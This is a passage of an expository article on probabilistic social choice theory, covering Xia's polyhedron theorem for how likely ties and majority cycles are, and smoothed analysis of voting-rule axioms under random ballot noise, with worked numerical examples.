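Suppose each of n voters chooses between candidates A and B by tossing a fair coin. A tie is impossible if n is odd, and if n is even its probability is C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ, which is close to √(2/(πn)), or about 2.5 percent with 1,000 voters. If each voter instead picks A with probability 0.51, the estimate for even n is multiplied by (4 · 0.51 · 0.49)^(n/2) = 0.9996^(n/2), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The probability of a tie is therefore zero, exponentially small, or of order n^(−1/2). The theorem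 extends these three cases to every event that can be described by linear inequalities on the histogram.

### From an event to a polyhedron

Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, begins with a three-way tie under Borda's rule with three alternatives. Write x(ABC) for the number of voters with the ranking ABC. The tie requires A's score to equal B's, and B's to equal C's:

2x(ABC) + 2x(ACB) + x(BAC) + x(CAB) = 2x(BAC) + 2x(BCA) + x(ABC) + x(CBA)

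2x(BAC) + 2x(BCA) + x(ABC) + x(CBA) = 2x(CAB) + 2x(CBA) + x(ACB) + x(BCA)

A third equation, for A and C, follows from these two and adds nothing.

Each equation can be written as two inequalities, one in each direction. Because scores are whole numbers, a strict inequality can also be written with ≤. For example, "C scores less than A" means that C's score minus A's is at most −1. An event of this kind is therefore a list of inequalities Mx ≤ b, where x is the histogram, M is a matrix of whole numbers and b is a list of constants. The number of possible rankings is q = m!.

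- The **polyhedron** of the event is the set of all points in q-dimensional space that satisfy Mx ≤ b.
- Its **characteristic cone** is the set of points that satisfy Mx ≤ 0, with every constant replaced by zero.
- The **dimension** d of the cone is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains it.

The cone matters more than the polyhedron because it describes the polyhedron's shape far from the origin, where the histograms of large electorates lie. For example, the polyhedron for the event that A's majority margin over B is between 0 and 2 is a slab with full dimension, but the slab gets no thicker as n grows. Its cone, obtained by replacing the 2 with 0, is the flat set where A and B tie, which has one dimension fewer. A near-tie within a fixed number of votes therefore becomes rare at the same rate as an exact tie.

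For the three-way Borda tie, two independent equations reduce the six dimensions to d = 4. If only A and B tie and C trails, one equation remains and d = 5. A majority cycle from A to B to C and back to A requires three margins of at least 1 but no equation. One ballot each of ABC, BCA and CAB makes all three margins positive, so small moves in any direction stay inside the cone, and d = 6.

### The theorem

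The theorem applies to the semi-random model, in which an adversary picks distributions from a set Π. It requires every distribution in Π to give each ranking at least a fixed minimum probability, and it requires Π to be closed, meaning that Π contains its limit points. An attainable average is a weighted average of distributions in Π. These averages form the convex hull of Π, and the adversary can make the expected shares of the rankings match any of them, up to rounding.

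In what follows, Θ(f(n)) means a quantity that stays between two positive constant multiples of f(n), Ω(f(n)) one that is at least such a multiple, and O(f(n)) one that is at most such a multiple. Xia proved that both the largest and the smallest probability the adversary can bring about take one of three forms:

| Probability | Largest, if | Smallest, if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no profile with n voters satisfies the inequalities | the same condition |
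| exp(−Θ(n)) | some profile does, but no attainable average is in the cone | some profile does, but at least one attainable average is outside the cone |
| Θ(n^((d − q)/2)) | some profile does, and at least one attainable average is in the cone | some profile does, and every attainable average is in the cone |

Suppose the adversary can give each voter either a fair coin or one that lands on A with probability 1/3. The largest probability of a tie is of order n^(−1/2), which the adversary achieves by giving every voter a fair coin. The smallest is exponentially small, because biased coins move the average away from a tie. For the event that A gets at least half the votes, the largest probability is constant and the smallest is again exponentially small. If the biased coin instead lands on A with probability 2/3, the smallest probability of this event is also constant.

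When Π contains a single distribution, the two columns coincide. Under IC this distribution is uniform, so all alternatives tie in every score and head-to-head comparison. It lies in the cone of the three-way Borda tie, whose probability is therefore of order n^((4 − 6)/2) = 1/n. It also lies in the cone of the majority cycle, where d = q, so the probability of a cycle is of constant order, consistent with the 8.8 percent limit. The probability of a Pareto violation decreases exponentially because a violation requires half the entries of the histogram to be zero, and the uniform distribution has no zero entries.

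Cycles also fall in the exponential case under Perturbed Culture with a fixed θ above 0. If the reference ranking is ABC, A's expected margin over each rival is θn. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far sums stray from their expected values, the probability that A fails to beat at least one rival is at most 2·exp(−nθ²/2). With 1,000 voters and θ = 0.2, this bound is about four in a billion.

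Many events are unions of several polyhedra, such as one for each direction of a cycle. The probability of such an event is at least that of its most probable polyhedron and at most the sum over all of them. Only polyhedra that contain some n-voter profile and whose cone contains the chosen average count toward the rate. Among these, the one with the largest dimension determines the rate, because the number of polyhedra does not depend on n. An adversary who wants the event to occur picks the average that maximizes this dimension, and one who wants to prevent it picks the average that minimizes it.

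### Why each lost dimension costs a factor of √n

The n ballots fix the sum of the histogram's entries, which leaves q − 1 directions in which it can vary. In each direction it typically strays from its expected value by about √n. So it has about n^((q − 1)/2) likely values, each with probability of order n^(−(q − 1)/2). Only about n^((d − 1)/2) of these values lie in the polyhedron, and multiplying the two gives

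n^((d − 1)/2) · n^(−(q − 1)/2) = n^((d − q)/2).

To turn this estimate into an upper bound, Xia reveals the ballots in stages. For the three-way Borda tie, one can first learn which voters hold one of the rankings BCA, CAB and CBA, and then learn exactly which of the three each of them holds. A tie now requires

x(ABC) = 2x(BCA) + 2x(CAB) + 3x(CBA) − n,

x(ACB) = n − x(BCA) − 2x(CAB) − 2x(CBA),

x(BAC) = n − 2x(BCA) − x(CAB) − 2x(CBA).

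Only one combination of the three unknown counts satisfies the constraints. Since their total is known, the counts can vary in two independent directions, by about √n in each, so no single combination has probability above order 1/n. For other polyhedra, the constants in b may allow several combinations, but Xia proves that their number stays bounded as n grows.

The lower bound is harder to prove. Xia chooses the voters' distributions so that the expected histogram is close to a point in the cone, then moves a distance of order √n into the cone, where the inequalities that are not forced to be equations hold by a margin. A region there contains at least order n^((d − 1)/2) whole-number points. The proof must also show that each of these points has probability at least of order n^(−(q − 1)/2), even though the voters may have different distributions. Extending a 1956 argument by Wassily Hoeffding,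 Xia shows that for a given expected histogram, the probability of a point is lowest for some assignment of distributions to voters that uses at most 2^q different distributions. The ordinary multinomial formula can then be applied to each group of voters who share a distribution, whatever the group's size.

Central limit theorems approximate the histogram by a normal distribution, but the known bounds on the approximation error are too large to distinguish a rate of 1/n from zero. These bounds are of order n^(−1/2) or larger. With 10,000 voters, the error could be around 0.01, while the probability of a three-way Borda tie is about 0.00003.

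The constant for this tie comes from a random walk. Subtracting 1, the average score per ballot, from each score means that every ballot moves the three totals by some arrangement of 1, 0 and −1. The six possible moves correspond to the steps from a point in a triangular grid to its six neighbours, and all six are equally probable under IC. A three-way tie is a return to the starting point after n steps, which has probability close to √3/(2πn), or about 0.28 percent for 100 voters. According to Xia, Thierry Marchant noted in 2001 that Cyril Domb had obtained equivalent formulas in a 1960 paper on the physics of crystals.

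Under IAC, the histogram spreads over a range of width n instead of √n, so each equation, which removes one dimension, reduces the probability by a factor of order n. The three-way Borda tie requires two equations and has probability of order 1/n². Copeland's 5/(8n) rate for single-voter abstention is an example with one equation.

### How often elections end in ties

Marchant asked in 2001 how probable ties are under IC for rules beyond a few scoring rules. Xia answered this for most familiar rules by finding the dimension of each set of tied profiles. For rules with several rounds, an alternative counts as a tied winner if it wins under some way of breaking the ties that arise during the rounds. The table gives the probability that exactly k of the m alternatives tie for first place in a large IC electorate.

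| Rule | Probability of a k-way tie |
|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, veto | Θ(n^(−(k − 1)/2)), or 0 if no profile with n voters has such a tie |
| Instant runoff, Coombs | Θ(n^(−(k − 1)/2)), but 0 if m = k = 3 and n is divisible by neither 2 nor 3 |
| Maximin, Schulze | Θ(n^(−(k − 1)/2)) |
| Ranked pairs | Θ(n^(−1/2)) for k = 2; upper and lower bounds for larger k |
| Copeland | Θ(1) if k is odd or k ≤ m − 2; otherwise 0 for odd n and a negative power of n for even n |

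The same rates hold for the largest probability in the semi-random model whenever the uniform distribution is an attainable average.

For most rules, a tie among k alternatives requires k − 1 equations to hold, which explains the exponent. Under plurality with three alternatives, a two-way tie for first place has probability close to (3/4)·√(3/(πn)), and a three-way tie has probability close to 3√3/(2πn) if 3 divides n. With 3,000 voters, these are 1.3 percent and 0.03 percent. Xia mentions that, for county offices, the 2019 Code of Alabama settles a tie between "the two highest candidates" by lot but does not specify what happens if three candidates tie.

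Copeland's rule is the exception because its scores take few values. In a majority cycle among three alternatives, each has exactly one victory, so all three tie even though no margin is zero. With four alternatives and odd n, there are six head-to-head victories. If a sole winner had only two, the other three alternatives would share four, so at least one of them would also have two. Copeland therefore has a sole winner only if one alternative wins all three of its contests, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Under IC, the probability of a tie tends to 1/2 − (3/π)·arcsin(1/3), or about 17.5 percent, as n grows.

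The remaining Copeland cases have k even and equal to m or m − 1. For example, four alternatives can all tie only if there are draws, since six pairwise victories cannot be split equally among them. Draws are impossible when the number of voters n is odd, so the tie is too. When n is even, the tie needs at least two draws, so its probability is of order 1/n. In general, these ties need k/2 draws and have probability Θ(n^(−k/4)) when n is even.

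One refinement applies when k = m − 1 and a draw earns less than half a point. Let ℓ be the smallest number of draws that together earn a whole number of points. If k is larger than ℓ(ℓ + 1), then ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2 draws are enough for a k-way tie, and the probability is Θ(n^(−ℓ(ℓ + 1)/4)). For example, if a draw earns no points, then ℓ = 1, and a six-way tie among seven alternatives needs one draw instead of three.

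The probability of a tie is harder to determine for ranked pairs because equal victories can be processed in any order, and different orders can elect different alternatives. With t separate pairs of equal victories there are 2^t orders, so about log k equations might produce k winners, rather than the k − 1 equations one would expect. Xia proves that this happens if there are enough other alternatives. For m ≥ k + 5⌈log k⌉, the probability of k winners is at least of order n^(−⌈log k⌉/2). The upper bound is n raised to a negative power of order log k / log log k, so the two bounds don't match.

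Events that require head-to-head draws can be much rarer than ties in score. An alternative is a weak Condorcet winner if no other alternative beats it head to head. If there are k weak Condorcet winners, each pair of them must draw, so k(k − 1)/2 independent equations must hold. The probability of exactly three weak Condorcet winners is therefore of order n^(−3/2), compared with 1/n for a three-way Borda tie.

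As a check, Xia drew 100,000 IC profiles with four alternatives for each of several electorate sizes between 20 and 200 voters. The share of profiles with a tie of any kind fell like 1/√n for Borda, instant runoff, maximin and ranked pairs, and stayed level for Copeland. In recorded elections, by contrast, Copeland was among the rules that tied least often.

### When an adversary can keep majority cycles likely

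*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) introduced the semi-random model and applied an earlier version of the polyhedron theorem to Condorcet's paradox. A weak cycle is a closed chain of at least three alternatives in which each beats or ties with the next. If no attainable average contains a weak cycle, the probability of a majority cycle is exponentially small whatever the adversary does. If at least one does, the adversary can keep the probability above some positive constant for infinitely many n. Intermediate rates such as 1/n do not occur, because strict majorities always define a cone of full dimension.

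The restriction on the adversary makes all the difference. Let Π consist of Perturbed Culture distributions with θ = 1/2, and vary the reference rankings the adversary may use:

| Available reference rankings | Probability of a majority cycle in a large electorate |
|---|---|
| ABC | Exponentially small |
| ABC and ACB | Exponentially small |
| ABC and BCA | Can stay near 15.6% |
| ABC, BCA and CAB | Can approach 100% |

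With ABC and ACB, A beats both rivals in every attainable average, so no weak cycle can arise. With ABC and BCA, the adversary can split the voters evenly, so that B beats C by a wide margin and A is expected to draw with both. A cycle then arises whenever A happens to beat B and lose to C. A's two margins have a correlation of 5/9, so the probability of a cycle tends to 1/4 − arcsin(5/9)/(2π) ≈ 0.156.

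If CAB is also available and the adversary splits the voters into three equal groups, each majority in the cycle has an expected margin of n/6. By Hoeffding's inequality, the cycle fails to appear with probability at most 3·exp(−n/72), which is less than three in a million for 999 voters. With three voters, the same assignment gave a cycle only 21.5 percent of the time. Each ballot is as noisy as before, but the noise averages out in a large electorate, so the cycle almost always appears.

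If Π treats all alternatives alike, meaning that it contains every renamed version of each of its distributions, then the uniform distribution is an attainable average. All its margins are zero, so every chain is a weak cycle. The theorem therefore rules out cycles only if Π treats some alternatives differently from others. This is a substantive assumption about the electorate, and noise alone does not remove the need for it.

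Xia also concludes that, among models in which all voters draw independently from one distribution, IC asymptotically maximizes the probability of Condorcet's paradox. This is true of the rate, which cannot exceed a constant, but not of the probability itself. If every voter draws from an equal mixture of the three distributions in the last row of the table, a cycle also becomes almost certain, whereas its probability under IC is 8.8 percent.

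### Anonymity, neutrality and a single winner

A rule is anonymous if the outcome does not depend on who cast which ballot, and neutral if renaming the alternatives on all ballots renames the winner in the same way. No rule that always returns one winner can have both properties for every number of voters. For example, two voters may rank the only two alternatives, A and B, in opposite orders. If the rule elects A, neutrality requires it to elect B when the names are swapped. But swapping the names only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so anonymity requires it to elect A again.

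For more alternatives, call a renaming a symmetry of a profile if it leaves the histogram unchanged. Suppose every alternative has a symmetry that moves it. Whichever alternative wins, some symmetry turns it into a different one without changing the histogram, so any rule must violate anonymity or neutrality at this profile. If some alternative stays in place under every symmetry, a rule can satisfy both axioms by electing it, and Xia proved that a single rule can do this for all such profiles. The lowest possible violation rate is therefore the probability of drawing a profile in which each alternative is moved by at least one symmetry.

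With three alternatives, swapping two leaves the third in place. The smallest set of symmetries that moves all three consists of the two rotations, A to B to C to A and its reverse, together with the identity. A histogram with these symmetries must satisfy

x(ABC) = x(BCA) = x(CAB) and x(ACB) = x(BAC) = x(CBA).

Two numbers determine it, so d = 2. With q = 6, the probability is of order n^((2 − 6)/2) = n^(−2).

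With four alternatives, swapping A with B and C with D moves every alternative. Doing this twice restores the original names, so the renaming sorts the 24 rankings into 12 pairs. The two rankings in each pair must be equally common, so the set of profiles has dimension d = 12, and its probability is of order n^((12 − 24)/2) = n^(−6).

Both figures match Xia's general result. Suppose the symmetries form a group of g renamings, counting the identity. No renaming except the identity leaves any ranking unchanged, so the group divides the m! rankings into m!/g classes of size g, and d = m!/g. The rate is

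n^(−(m!/2)(1 − 1/g)),

where g is the size of the smallest group that moves every alternative. Xia found that g is 2 for even m, 3 for odd multiples of 3, 5 for odd multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3, and 6 for all other m. Putting in m = 3 and g = 3 gives an exponent of −2, and m = 4 and g = 2 gives −6. For five alternatives it is already −48. These rates apply under IC and whenever the uniform distribution is an attainable average. If no attainable average has the required symmetries, the violation rate is exponentially small.

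Moulin proved in 1983 that a single-winner rule for n voters and m alternatives can be both anonymous and neutral exactly when m is not a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1. With three alternatives, the two axioms therefore conflict only if 3 divides n, and with four, only if n is even.

With three voters, the symmetric profiles are the twelve majority cycles listed above. As the number of voters n grows, the probability of a cycle under IC approaches a positive constant, while the probability of a symmetric profile shrinks toward zero. When 3 divides n, the latter is close to 9/(π²n²), or about one in 100,000 for 300 voters.

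Common tie-breaking methods do much worse than this. If a fixed alphabetical order decides between A and B, swapping their names on all ballots leaves the tie and the winner unchanged, which violates neutrality. If one designated voter decides, the rule violates anonymity. With either method, the violation rate of every scoring rule is at least of order n^(−1/2) for infinitely many n. Under plurality with three alternatives and 300 voters, the probability of a two-way tie for first place is about 4 percent.

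Xia proposes breaking ties with the most common ranking among those that have a unique number of supporters. This method can fail only if every ranking has the same number of supporters as at least one other. The m! counts then take at most m!/2 different values, so the violation rate is O(n^(−m!/4)). This rate is optimal for every even m, and for four alternatives it is n^(−6). For three alternatives it is n^(−3/2), slightly worse than the optimal n^(−2).

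### What the rates leave out

The theorem gives the exponent but not the constant, which can depend on the event, Π and the number of alternatives. In the two-candidate election above, a lean of 51 to 49 puts the tie in the exponential case. This lean lowers the probability of a tie only from 2.5 to 2.1 percent with 1,000 voters, but from 0.25 percent to about five in a trillion with 100,000. A committee or a small town may have too few voters for the difference between a polynomial and an exponential rate to matter.

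The number of alternatives, m, also has to stay fixed while n grows. Under veto, a two-way tie has probability of order n^(−1/2) for any fixed m. But if there are at least two more alternatives than voters, at least two alternatives receive no last-place votes, so the election always ends in a tie.

The voters' noise must be independent. The adversary can correlate voters' leanings by assigning them similar distributions, but the model excludes events, such as a scandal or a storm, that move everyone at once afterward. Suppose there are two candidates, and A's level of support is itself random, uniform between 0 and 1. The probability of a tie is then 1/(n + 1) for even n, which is neither n^(−1/2) nor exponentially small. With 1,000 voters, that is 0.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when each voter flips a fair coin.

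Finally, every ranking must be possible for every voter. Otherwise, an adversary could assign half the voters to A and half to B and produce a tie with probability 1, even though the cone is one dimension short of full. The condition is sometimes easy to work around. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) applies the results on ties to a distribution that gives two of the six rankings probability zero. Plurality depends only on first places, and each voter still has a positive probability of ranking each of the three alternatives first, so the theorem applies with q = 3 categories instead of six.

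Kavner and Xia also studied how much the voters' total welfare changes, on average, if they keep revising their plurality votes in response to the current totals. The average change comes almost entirely from ties and near-ties between the two leading alternatives, which have probability of order n^(−1/2). The change in a single election can be as large as order n, so the probability of a tie alone shows only that the average change is at most of order √n. By tracking which voters are present when a tie occurs, Kavner and Xia proved that the average change stays bounded as the electorate grows. For even n, it is a loss or a gain depending on how common the two leading rankings are.

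## Which axioms hold after small random changes to the ballots

Applying Xia's theorem requires finding the dimension of every polyhedron on which an axiom fails. Flanigan and colleagues used a simpler test that is somewhat less precise and less general. They let an adversary choose any profile, change each ballot slightly at random, and ask whether the axiom still fails.

The idea, called smoothed analysis, comes from computer science. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimization, needs exponentially many steps on some contrived inputs but is fast in practice. In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by adding a little random noise to the worst possible input and bounding the expected running time. Kavner and Xia credit Baumeister and colleagues and, independently, Xia with applying this method to voting in 2020. In elections, the noise can represent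 small changes in people's stated preferences from day to day and with the way a survey asks for them.

### The noise and the two verdicts

A number φ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of noise, which acts on each ballot independently. At φ = 0 every ballot stays as it was, and at φ = 1 every ballot is uniformly random, which is IC. The noise can take many forms between these values, as long as its probabilities vary continuously with φ and don't depend on the names of the alternatives. For example, if ABC turns into BAC with probability 0.1, then CAB must turn into ACB with probability 0.1. The Mallows model fits this description, with each voter's starting ballot as the central ranking.

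For a fixed φ, this is a special case of the semi-random model. The set Π contains one distribution for each possible starting ranking, all with the same shape. Xia's model also allows distributions that differ in shape or favour particular alternatives. Flanigan and colleagues consider that extra generality modest when the noise is small. Because their noise treats all alternatives alike, some average of the distributions in Π is always uniform, so the adversary can make ties as likely as under IC, up to a constant factor.

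There are two possible verdicts on a rule and an axiom:

- The rule **smoothed-satisfies** the axiom if, for every φ above 0, the violation rate tends to zero as the electorate grows, even for the worst starting profile and for any noise level from φ up to 1.
- The rule **smoothed-violates** the axiom if some starting profile and some φ above 0 exist such that, at every noise level up to φ, the violation rate tends to 1 as one adds identical copies of the profile.

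A rule can fall into neither category. For example, a rule that violated an axiom exactly when the number of ABC ballots was odd would fail it about half the time in a large electorate with noisy ballots. None of the rules and axioms that Flanigan and colleagues studied behave like this.

Both definitions check the axiom on the noisy ballots, as if these were the voters' true preferences. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) instead evaluates the winner by how much voters value each alternative before any noise. An adversary chooses these values, and noise enters only when voters turn them into rankings. With less noise, a voting rule can guarantee less of the achievable welfare. Noise can help because voters reverse a strong preference less often than a weak one, so the mix of ballots gives some information about how strong preferences are.

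### Failures that noise doesn't remove

Multiplying the nine-voter profile from the first section by 1,000 gives 4,000 voters with ABC, 3,000 with CBA and 2,000 with BCA. Plurality elects A, who leads C by 1,000 votes, although B is the Condorcet winner and beats A by 1,000 votes. Overturning either lead takes at least 500 changed ballots, or one in 18, so plurality still fails to elect the Condorcet winner if fewer ballots than that change.

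Flanigan and colleagues prove that a counterexample surrounded by other counterexamples in this way always leads to smoothed violation. Suppose the axiom still fails whenever less than a share r of the ballots changes. Choose φ so low that each ballot changes with probability at most r/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a share r or more of the ballots changes is then at most

exp(−r²n/2).

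In the example, r is 1/18 and n is 9,000. If each ballot changes with probability at most 1/36, the chance that the failure disappears is below one in a million. A larger electorate makes the failure more likely to persist, because the share of changed ballots stays closer to its expected value.

For a hyperplane rule, the winner stays the same in a ball around any profile that is not on one of the hyperplanes. A single counterexample without ties is therefore usually enough. Flanigan and colleagues found such examples for every violation they examined of four axioms, the first of which is the Condorcet criterion. The other three also have small counterexamples:

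- The **majority criterion** requires a rule to elect any alternative that more than half the voters rank first. If 7 voters have the ranking BAC and 5 have ACB, Borda elects A by 17 points to 14, although B has 7 of the 12 first places.
- **Consistency** requires that if an electorate splits into groups that would each elect the same alternative, the whole electorate elects it too. Let one group have 5 voters with ABC, 4 with BCA and 4 with CAB, and another have 4 with ACB and 3 with CAB. Maximin elects A in each group. In the combined electorate of 20, C beats both A and B by 11 to 9 and wins.
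- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA)** requires that the winner cannot lose to another alternative if no voter changes the order of those two. In the nine-voter profile, plurality elects A with four first places. If the two BCA voters switch to CBA, C wins with five, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

None of these results depends on a tie, so each example is still a counterexample after small changes. Majority cycles don't depend on ties either, so the cycle among three equal groups of voters in the previous section remained despite the noise.

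Flanigan and colleagues suggest that noise doesn't help because the rules are simple. A rule that people can understand tends to treat similar profiles similarly, so its failures occur across whole groups of similar profiles rather than at isolated ones.

### Failures that require a near-tie

If an axiom can fail only on a finite number of hyperplanes, noise does make the probability of failure approach zero as the number of voters, n, grows. Flanigan and colleagues show that the histogram of a large noisy electorate approximately follows a multidimensional normal distribution, whatever the starting profile. A normal distribution gives a hyperplane probability zero because a hyperplane has no volume. The probability that the histogram lies on one is therefore at most the approximation error, which is of order n^(−1/2). Xia's theorem gives sharper rates for some events, such as three-way ties.

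The first application is to resolvability, which requires a rule to return a single winner. Most hyperplane rules produce ties only on a hyperplane, so they smoothed-satisfy resolvability. Copeland's rule smoothed-violates it because its ties from majority cycles persist at every nearby profile.

The second application is stability against small groups of voters. A rule is stable against groups of size k at a profile if no k voters can change the outcome by changing their ballots. Stability fails near a hyperplane as well as on it, so the counterexamples form a slab around each hyperplane. Measured in shares of the electorate, the slab's thickness is of order k/n, while the noise moves the histogram by about 1/√n. If k grows more slowly than √n, the slab becomes thin compared with the noise, and the histogram almost always lands outside it.

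Suppose a million voters each choose between two alternatives by tossing a fair coin. The margin has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. Ten voters can overturn a margin of at most 20 votes, which occurs in fewer than 2 percent of elections. A thousand voters can overturn a margin of up to 2,000, which occurs in about 95 percent of elections.

Flanigan and colleagues proved that under every hyperplane rule, including Copeland, a small group of voters is unlikely to be able to change the outcome after noise is added to the ballots. A group that cannot change the outcome cannot gain by misreporting or staying home, or make a winner lose by ranking it higher. Hyperplane rules therefore smoothed-satisfy strategy-proofness, participation and monotonicity, both for single voters and for groups smaller than order √n, where n is the number of voters.

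The guarantee doesn't cover groups that make up a fixed share of the electorate. In an election with 1,000 copies of the nine-voter profile, for example, 2,000 of the ABC voters can still gain under instant runoff by reporting BAC, even after small changes to the other ballots.

### Results by rule and axiom

In the table, "always" means the rule satisfies the axiom at every profile, "after noise" means it smoothed-satisfies the axiom but fails it at some profile, and "no" means it smoothed-violates the axiom. Kemeny–Young elects the top alternative in the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters.

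| Rule | Condorcet | Majority | Consistency | IIA | Single winner | Small-group stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | always | always | no | after noise | after noise |
| Borda, veto and other scoring rules | no | no | always | no | after noise | after noise |
| Maximin, Kemeny–Young | always | always | no | no | after noise | after noise |
| Copeland | always | always | no | no | no | after noise |

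In the first four columns, noise doesn't help, since every worst-case violation is also a smoothed violation. The results differ between columns because the axioms allow different numbers of ballots to vary. IIA and participation both compare several profiles, but IIA allows every voter to submit a new ranking at once, whereas participation removes only one voter, which can change the outcome only near a tie.

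This partly settles the choice between the two properties in Moulin's theorem, the Condorcet criterion and participation. Maximin always elects the Condorcet winner, and its probability of violating participation goes to zero as a noisy electorate grows. Plurality always satisfies participation, but from some starting profiles it almost certainly fails to elect the Condorcet winner, even as the electorate grows. Maximin therefore does better than plurality on these two axioms when ballots are noisy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem similarly matters less in a large noisy electorate, where a single voter can almost never manipulate plurality even though it is not a dictatorship.

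A single well-chosen starting profile is still enough for a "no" in the table, so a "no" doesn't show how common such profiles are. Plurality and Borda both have a "no" for the Condorcet criterion, but plurality fails it far more often than Borda under IAC with five alternatives.

### The dependence on the least likely ranking

The verdict "after noise" promises only that the violation rate vanishes eventually. Let p be the smallest probability that the noise gives to any ranking. For failures confined to hyperplanes, the general bound on the violation rate is a constant that depends on the rule and on m, multiplied by

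1/(√n · p^(3/2)).

If p becomes ten times smaller, the bound requires a thousand times as many voters to guarantee the same violation rate. Flanigan and colleagues point out that earlier bounds for the semi-random model have the same weakness.

Consider Mallows noise with five alternatives and φ = 0.5. The least likely outcome for a ballot is a full reversal, which disagrees with the original on all ten pairs. Its probability is

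p = 0.5¹⁰ / (1 · 1.5 · 1.75 · 1.875 · 1.9375) ≈ 0.0001.

Even if we set the constant to 1, guaranteeing a violation rate of 1 percent takes about 10¹⁶ voters, more than a million times the world's population. It takes this many even though the noise is substantial, with each voter's first choice keeping its place with a probability of only 52 percent.

The number of voters actually needed can be far lower. Suppose half the voters start from one ranking of the five alternatives and half from its reverse. Under plurality, the two alternatives at the ends of the ranking have the same expected number of votes, and they tie with probability close to 0.71/√n, which is about 1 percent for n = 5,000 voters.

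Some dependence on p is unavoidable without further assumptions about the noise. If the noise turns a ballot into each of the other rankings with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone, then until n is large compared with 1/(p · m!), there is a good chance that no ballot changes, so a single bad profile is enough to rule out any guarantee. Flanigan and colleagues don't claim that the cubic dependence is the best possible.

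### How fast violations vanish under Mallows noise

Mallows noise often swaps neighbouring alternatives but rarely reverses a full ranking. Flanigan and colleagues used this to derive bounds that don't depend on p.

Their argument for plurality first disposes of weak alternatives. A plurality winner needs at least n/m first places. An alternative that expects fewer than n/(2m) reaches that number with probability at most exp(−n/(6m)). The remaining danger is a tie between two stronger alternatives. Mallows noise never puts an alternative first on a ballot with probability above 1/(1 + φ), so the result of each ballot stays uncertain, and two strong alternatives tie with probability at most of order √(m/(nφ)). Adding this up over at most m² pairs gives a bound of order

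m^(5/2)/√(nφ)

on the probability of a tied result, apart from the exponentially small term for weak alternatives. For five alternatives and φ = 0.5, again with the constant set to 1, a violation rate of 1 percent now takes about 60 million voters instead of 10¹⁶. For stability against groups of k voters, the bound is larger by a factor of order k.

The four rules that Flanigan and colleagues analysed differ sharply in how many voters they need before ties become improbable.

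| Rule | Number of voters, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Plurality | anything well above m⁵/φ is enough |
| Borda | anything well above m⁶/φ is enough |
| Veto | at least (1/φ)^(m − 2) is necessary |
| Maximin | at least (1/φ)^⌊m/2⌋ / m is necessary |

The number of voters required is polynomial in m for plurality and Borda but exponential in m for veto and maximin. With six alternatives, halving φ from 1/5 to 1/10 doubles this number for plurality and Borda, and multiplies it by 16 for veto and by 8 for maximin.

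The reason is that veto counts only last places, and most of the swaps made by Mallows noise don't change which alternative is last. Suppose that there are 20 alternatives and 10,000 voters, φ is 0.5, and all voters start with A and B in their top two places, half of them in each order. The noise moves A or B to last place on a given ballot with a probability of about three in a million. So there is about a 97 percent chance that this happens on no ballot, and A and B tie with no last places. A voter who prefers A can then break the tie by ranking B last, which violates strategy-proofness. Under plurality, the same starting profile leads to a tie with a probability of only about 0.5 percent, because every swap of A and B at the top of a ballot changes the count.

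Maximin depends on head-to-head majorities, which can be almost as insensitive to the noise. The adversary places A and B ten places apart on every ballot. Half the voters prefer A, half prefer B, and both alternatives beat all the others. With the same number of alternatives and voters and the same φ, the noise reverses A and B on only about 0.4 percent of ballots. The probability that A and B lose equally many supporters, and so remain tied, is about 6 percent.

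Under the general bound, all four rules seem to improve at about the same rate. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule matters much more if voters' opinions rarely change drastically. They also suggest that restricting the noise to small changes might remove the need to assume that it is independent across voters.

### Arrow's theorem

In the version of Arrow's theorem for rules that elect a single winner, no rule satisfies all of IIA, unanimity and non-dictatorship when there are three or more alternatives. Unanimity requires a rule to elect any alternative that every voter ranks first. Noise doesn't remove the usual violations of IIA, so one might expect the theorem to hold after noise as well.

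Arrow's impossibility theorem no longer holds if unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) need only hold with high probability after small random changes to the ballots, but the reason is trivial. A rule that elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except one, chosen arbitrarily, satisfies non-dictatorship outright because of that exception. Unanimity can fail only at the exceptional profile. IIA can fail only there and at profiles where every voter orders some pair of alternatives exactly as they do there. The random changes produce any of these profiles with exponentially small probability, so the rule satisfies both axioms in this smoothed sense.

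Flanigan and colleagues consider this unsatisfying and propose a stronger axiom, local non-dictatorship. It holds at a profile if every voter could submit some ranking whose first choice would not win, with all other ballots unchanged. The rule above fails it at almost every profile, because voter 1 gets their first choice whatever they submit. Flanigan and colleagues left open whether any rule can smoothed-satisfy IIA, unanimity and local non-dictatorship together.

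With the axioms exactly as defined, a trivial rule satisfies them all except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The rule elects a fixed alternative A unless all voters rank the same alternative first, in which case it elects that one. Unanimity always holds. With two or more voters, local non-dictatorship also always holds, since any voter can rank first an alternative other than A that the other voters don't all rank first, and that alternative loses. IIA can fail only if every voter prefers the same other alternative to A. After the noise, each voter ranks A first with at least some fixed positive probability, so the probability of such a failure shrinks exponentially.

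This rule works because unanimity is a weak requirement that applies to almost no profile once there is noise. The rule also blatantly favours A, so a natural fix is to require neutrality as well. Smoothed satisfaction must also hold at φ = 1, where the ballots follow IC. A proof that every neutral rule violates at least one of the three axioms with some fixed positive probability under IC would therefore show that the answer to the question with neutrality added is no.

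## Bounds on violations that apply to every voting rule

Maximin violates participation less and less often as a noisy electorate grows, and the classical impossibility theorems don't rule out a better rule whose failures are exponentially rare. Each theorem guarantees only one bad profile, which under IC with three alternatives has probability 6⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁻⁷⁸ for 100 voters. Since 2002, mathematicians have proved far higher lower bounds on the probability of a violation, which hold for every rule except a short list of degenerate ones and their close neighbours.

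### Kalai's formula for three alternatives

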